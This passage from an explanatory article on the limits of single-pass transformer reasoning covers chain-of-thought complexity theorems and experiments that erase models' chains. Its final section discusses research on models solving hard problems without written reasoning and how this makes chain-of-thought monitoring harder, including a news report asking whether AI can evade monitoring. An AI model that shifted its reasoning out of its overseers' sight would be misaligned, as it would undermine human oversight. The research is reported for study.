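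The proof begins by fixing some of the input bits so that the attention heads attend mostly to them. Each written token then depends on only a few of the bits that are still free. If the chain is much shorter than the input, fixing those few bits as well determines every token, including the answer, while most of the input can still vary. This is impossible for parity, because changing any one bit changes the answer.

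Amiri and colleagues also showed that for any task a machine with a fixed amount of memory can do, a hard-attention transformer needs either no steps or a number proportional to the input's length. This result is the closest any of these theorems comes to Brubaker's statement, but it doesn't carry over to every kind of attention. TC0 contains parity, multiplication and the median, so a wide enough log-precision transformer with ideal parameters needs no steps for them. To justify assuming hard attention, the researchers cite evidence that attention in trained language models often concentrates on a few tokens.

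Another question is whether extra steps always help. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that they do, provided the chain is already at least as long as the input. For any reasonable function r(n) ≥ n and any ε > 0, however small,

CoT(r(n)) is strictly smaller than CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

So some problems need more than n steps but no more than about n^1.01. The proof starts from a classical theorem that Turing machines can solve more problems when they have sufficiently more time. Together with Merrill and Sabharwal's simulations, the theorem implies that CoT(n) is smaller than CoT(n⁹). Le and colleagues narrow the gap with a technique called padding.

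Suppose CoT(n) and CoT(n²) were equal, and take a problem that a transformer solves with n³ steps. An input of 100 tokens then takes a million steps. Adding 1,000 meaningless stars makes the input 1,100 tokens long. A million is less than 1,100², so the padded problem belongs to CoT(n²). By assumption it also belongs to CoT(n), so some transformer solves it with a small multiple of 1,100 steps. Another transformer could take the original 100 tokens, write the 1,000 stars itself and then solve the padded problem the same way. For long inputs, it would finish in far fewer than n² steps. CoT(n³) would then equal CoT(n²), and repeating the argument leads to n⁵ and then n⁹, which contradicts the earlier result.

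The argument fails for chains shorter than the input because the transformer has to write the padding. Le and colleagues expect a similar hierarchy for those chains but have not proved one.

Neither the theorem nor a related conclusion about single passes depends on a conjecture. A log-precision transformer with a fixed number of parameters does only about n² work in one pass, so by the same classical theorem it cannot solve every problem in P, whereas a transformer that writes a polynomial number of steps can. The circuit bounds leave this question open because they also cover transformers that get wider as the input grows. Such arguments don't provide a natural example of a problem that needs the extra steps.

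### Cheaper ways to add depth

Merrill told Brubaker that chain of thought might not be the most efficient way around a transformer's limits, and for some problems it clearly isn't. To combine 1,000 rearrangements, a model that writes down each result needs about 1,000 passes in a row, while merging neighbours in pairs takes 10 rounds within a single pass. A transformer can do this pairwise merging at every input length if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) analyses transformers of this kind. Brösamle and Eckstein proved that with depth and width of this order, even low-precision softmax transformers can do any fixed-memory task without a chain of thought.

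A looped transformer gets the extra depth by running its fixed set of layers several times before it writes a token. One run corresponds to a circuit of fixed depth, so log n runs correspond to a circuit whose depth grows with log n. That depth is enough for the word problem but probably not for P-complete problems such as linear programming, because otherwise every problem in P would have circuits that shallow.

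Padding, a row of dots or other blank tokens placed before the answer, can also give a model more room to work. Since the dots are known in advance, the model can process them all in parallel, which is much faster than generating a chain of thought of the same length. The dots allow more parallel work, such as comparing many pairs of numbers at once, but they don't add depth. With polynomially many dots, a log-precision transformer is still confined to TC0. Amiri and colleagues proved that in the hard-attention model, no polynomial number of dots is enough to compute parity, although a linear number of meaningful tokens is.

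These alternatives are not enough for problems that seem to require long serial computations, but the chain itself can be made to use less computation. In an ordinary chain, every new token can attend to all the earlier ones, so the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the number of steps. Brösamle and Eckstein analysed a variant in which the model occasionally writes a summary and continues from the summary alone. It can still simulate a Turing machine in a number of steps proportional to the machine's running time, but the text it has to keep in context grows only with the memory the machine uses. For a computation that takes a million steps and uses a thousand memory cells, this reduces the number of times one token attends to another from about 500 billion to about a billion, ignoring constant factors.

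## Experiments on trained models with and without written steps

The proofs describe transformers with ideal parameters, which training may never produce. To see how much this matters, researchers mostly train small transformers on artificial problems, because they know what a single pass can in principle compute on them.

### Four tasks and three ways of training

Li and colleagues tested their theorems on four tasks. The first was adding a list of numbers modulo 2 or 7, which a log-precision transformer can do in a single pass. The other three seem to need many operations in a row: combining rearrangements of five objects, finding the output of a random circuit, and repeatedly squaring a number, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a prime each time. For example, starting from 3 with the prime 11, repeated squaring gives 9, 4, 5 and 3.

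They trained transformers of different depths from scratch in three ways. For the list 3, 5, 2 modulo 7, the running totals are 3, 1 and 3:

| Condition | What the model learns to produce | Does it read the running totals back? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 3, after the whole list | No |
| Hint | 3, 1, 3, one at each number in the list | No |
| Chain | 3, 1, 3, written after the list | Yes |

The hint condition controls for the extra labels that come with training on chains. A model that trains on chains sees many more correct labels than one that trains on answers, which alone might explain why it does better. In the hint condition, the model gets the same labels but must produce every running total in a single pass. If it still fails where the model trained on chains succeeds, the labels can't be the whole explanation.

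On the three tasks that seem to need many operations in a row, models with a chain always did better than models with hints, and the difference was largest for shallow models. For the rearrangements, models without a chain mostly got about 20 per cent of the digits right, which is what guessing a number from 1 to 5 would give. With a chain, even a one-layer model could do repeated squaring. In modular addition, shallow models with hints could handle lists of moderate length, but chains worked much better on long ones.

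The squaring result is weaker evidence about the limits of a single pass than it seems. Cryptographers believe that repeated squaring has no parallel shortcut when the divisor is the product of two suitable primes, but the divisors in the experiment were single primes below 1,000. There are only about 168,000 pairs of a starting number and a prime, so a wide enough network could look up the answer from the pair and the number of squarings. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their version doesn't meet the conditions of the conjecture. When models failed this task without a chain, therefore, either the networks were too small or training didn't find a solution.

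### Erasing the chain

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied what a trained model can still do if someone replaces its chain of thought with meaningless filler just before it answers. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that TC0 circuits can reach on random inputs. The filler carries nothing over from the passes that wrote the chain, so the model must compute its answer in a single pass over the question and the filler. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed the ceiling, however it was trained.

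Their main test is the word problem for A5, the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps. With the full set of 120, called S5, a circuit can count the rearrangements in the list that take an odd number of swaps, which rules out half the possible results and doubles the chance of guessing correctly. A5 has no such shortcut. If TC0 is smaller than NC1 at all large input lengths, a single pass on long random lists from A5 does essentially no better than guessing, which is right one time in 60.

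The proof extends the method of disguising a list with random rearrangements to circuits that are right only slightly more often than one time in 60. After the disguises are undone, the circuit's answers are scattered around the true result in a pattern that depends on the circuit but not on the list. In A5, such a pattern can't look the same around two different results unless all 60 answers are equally likely. Comparing the answers with the known pattern therefore identifies the true result, so the circuit could solve every list.

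He and colleagues also included two problems that TC0 circuits can solve completely. Z60 is addition modulo 60. A4 × Z5 pairs an even rearrangement of four objects with a number modulo 5. These are the results for four-layer transformers on lists of 128 elements:

| Problem | Ceiling | Trained with a chain | Same model, chain erased | Trained without a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z60 | 100% | 100% | About 1.7% | About 100% |
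| A4 × Z5 | 100% | 100% | About 1.7% | 25% |
| S5 | 1.7% | 100% | About 0.8% | About 1.7% |
| A5 | 1.7% | 100% | About 1.7% | About 1.7% |

On A5, models with a chain were always right at every length from 8 to 128. After erasure, their accuracy fell to between 1.48 and 1.88 per cent, compared with 1.67 per cent for guessing. Models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers reached 71 to 80 per cent on lists of 32 elements, but they also fell to chance after erasure.

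The models in the last column had the correct running result as a label at every position, as in Li and colleagues' hint condition. On A5, two-layer models could track about the first 8 elements of a list, four-layer models about 30 and eight-layer models about 110. An eight-layer model that applied one rearrangement per layer could track only 8, so these models must be combining several elements at once, as pairwise merging does. The number of elements they can track still has a limit that depends on their depth.

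In another experiment, the chain recorded only every second running result, or every fourth, and so on. Only the full chain raised accuracy above chance. He and colleagues conclude that a chain helps only when its length grows with the input, but this experiment can't show that, because a chain half as long as the input also grows with it. A lack of depth can't explain the failure either, because each step of the half-length chain combines only three elements, while models of the same depth tracked about 30 in one pass when they had a label at every position. Training probably failed because the half-length chain left out half the labels.

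### What a drop in accuracy shows

When He and colleagues erased the chain, accuracy on Z60 fell from 100 per cent to chance, just as it did on A5. Yet a transformer can add numbers modulo 60 in a single pass, and the models trained without a chain did so. On parity, models trained with a chain also fell to chance, about 50 per cent, when it was erased, while 15 of 18 models trained without one were right at least 99.7 per cent of the time.

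This is probably because a model trained with a chain only has to copy the final running result in its last pass, so it never learns to find the answer from the list alone. A drop in accuracy after the chain is erased therefore shows that this model relied on it. Showing that every transformer would need a chain also requires knowing the best accuracy a transformer could reach on the task without one.

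This matters when researchers test larger models, which have learned from far more varied text. He and colleagues put the same word problems to Qwen3 models, open-weight reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt described an object in one of 60 named orientations, listed the rotations to apply, and supplied a table of what each rotation does. For the largest model, the accuracy with its own chain and with filler was:

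| Problem | 4 rotations | 8 rotations | 16 rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | 62% / 1% | 29% / 1% | 4% / 2% |
| Z60 | 60% / 1% | 14% / 1% | 1% / 1% |
| A4 × Z5 | 65% / 3% | 24% / 1% | 4% / 3% |

He and colleagues had expected filler to do little harm on the two easier problems, and they acknowledge that they were wrong. The model stepped through all three problems in the same way. The prompts used the same names and differed only in the tables, so the wording didn't reveal that Z60 is ordinary addition.

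The scores with a chain are also far below what is possible. A linear number of steps is enough in theory, and the small transformers handled 128 elements perfectly, but Qwen3-32B solved only 29 per cent of the problems with eight elements. He and colleagues limited its chains to 2,048 tokens, which may explain some of the decline on longer lists, but eight look-ups in a table should fit within that limit. The model seems to have used a poor method or made careless mistakes, which theorems about expressivity don't address.

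On ordinary mathematics, the models depended heavily on their chains. He and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B and three smaller reasoning models on MATH-500, which has 500 competition-style problems. With filler, the four models' accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13 and 33 per cent. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on the 2024 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and by 69 on the 2025 problems. Qwen3 models given further reinforcement learning showed a similar pattern on MATH-500, even when the rewards were random.

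Nobody knows how well a model could do on these benchmarks, so the drops in accuracy show how much these models use their chains, but not whether a better-trained model of the same size would need one. The largest model kept the most accuracy on MATH-500 after erasure, which suggests that the need for a chain depends partly on the model.

Two further tests showed where in the chain the answer becomes available. When He and colleagues kept only the first part of Qwen3-32B's chains on AIME 2024, accuracy closely followed how often that part already contained the answer:

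| Part of the chain kept | Contains the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First 25% | 15.8% | 13.3% |
| First 50% | 38.3% | 33.3% |
| First 75% | 68.3% | 60.0% |

The model could rarely finish the remaining work without writing it out. Shuffling the sentences of a complete chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points on any model or benchmark, because the final pass only has to find the sentence that states the answer. Shuffling individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain, although the answer still appeared intact in 33 to 45 per cent of the shuffled chains. He and his colleagues attribute this to the serial work of putting the tokens back in order. A simpler explanation is that the model had never learned to read scrambled text, and they prove in their appendix that nothing about the chain itself can be inferred from a drop after shuffling.

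### When training finds the steps

The A4 × Z5 experiment is the clearest case of training failing to find a solution that exists. The task's 60 possible answers fall into 15 classes of four, and a circuit can find the right class by adding numbers. Models trained without a chain of thought almost always found the right class but guessed among its four members, so their accuracy was 25 per cent. A TC0 circuit can also identify the right member, but none of these models learned to do so.

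Labels for the intermediate results affected even what models could learn to do in a single pass. When He and colleagues trained models on final answers alone, accuracy stayed at chance on all four word problems, even for adding eight numbers modulo 60. On parity, accuracy reached 66 per cent with eight bits and 50 per cent with more.

Theory explains part of this difficulty. Suppose the answer is the parity of eight bits at unknown positions among 100. There are about 186 billion ways to choose eight positions, and a guess with seven of them right predicts the answer no better than a coin toss. Small adjustments to the parameters therefore barely improve the predictions. A chain that combines two bits at a time breaks the task into seven choices, each from fewer than 6,000 pairs. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024), Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved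 that gradient-based training on answers alone needs many updates to learn such parities. They also proved that a one-layer transformer can learn the task in a single update if training supplies the correct intermediate steps.

In 2025, Yu Huang and colleagues proved a similar result for harder problems in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*. They showed that gradient descent can train a fixed-depth transformer to solve NC1-complete problems by writing steps. Length generalization means handling longer inputs than those in the training data. Li's and He's groups trained separate models for each length, so their experiments don't test it.

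In Huang and colleagues' analysis, a model's ability to handle lists longer than those it trained on depends on how sharply its attention picks out the previous result and the next element of the list. Longer lists contain more tokens that could draw attention away from these two. How much longer the lists can be also depends on the algebraic structure of the problem. Where the model can't go far beyond its training lengths, it can train on chains of thought it generated for somewhat longer lists, and repeating this extends its range.

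These guarantees cover small transformers on artificial tasks. The parity result also relies on someone supplying the right intermediate steps, whereas a model trained on ordinary text has only the steps that people happened to write down.

### Hard problems without written reasoning

Frontier models have become much better at solving problems without writing any working. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) draws on the institute's own tests. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on those tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems estimated to take strong competition students about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the tests had managed problems estimated to take about 6 minutes at most.

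OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links such improvements to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Researchers measure prediction quality by perplexity, which falls as predictions improve. OpenAI found that lower perplexity and some changes to the architecture improve reasoning without a chain of thought.

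These results don't contradict the theorems, which guarantee failure only on sufficiently long inputs, while competition problems are usually a few sentences long. The forty minutes is a student's time, much of which goes to ideas that lead nowhere. A model might process several ideas in parallel in a single pass, or match the problem to a similar one in its training data. Nobody has proved that any of these problems needs a longer chain of operations than one pass allows, and the known upper bounds on opaque serial depth are in the thousands even for small models.

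The connection with perplexity makes sense if training usually leaves models well below what a single pass can do. The four-layer models in the study by He and colleagues scored 25 per cent on a problem where a single pass could score 100. Better training could close a gap like that without adding layers, and something similar is probably happening in much larger models.

Changing a transformer's architecture can also increase its depth. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover et al., 2026) cites reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, and shows that the same ceiling applies to such a model if it repeats its layers a fixed number of times. If the number of repetitions grows with the length of the problem, the ceiling no longer applies, because the repetitions do the serial work that a chain of thought would otherwise do in writing.
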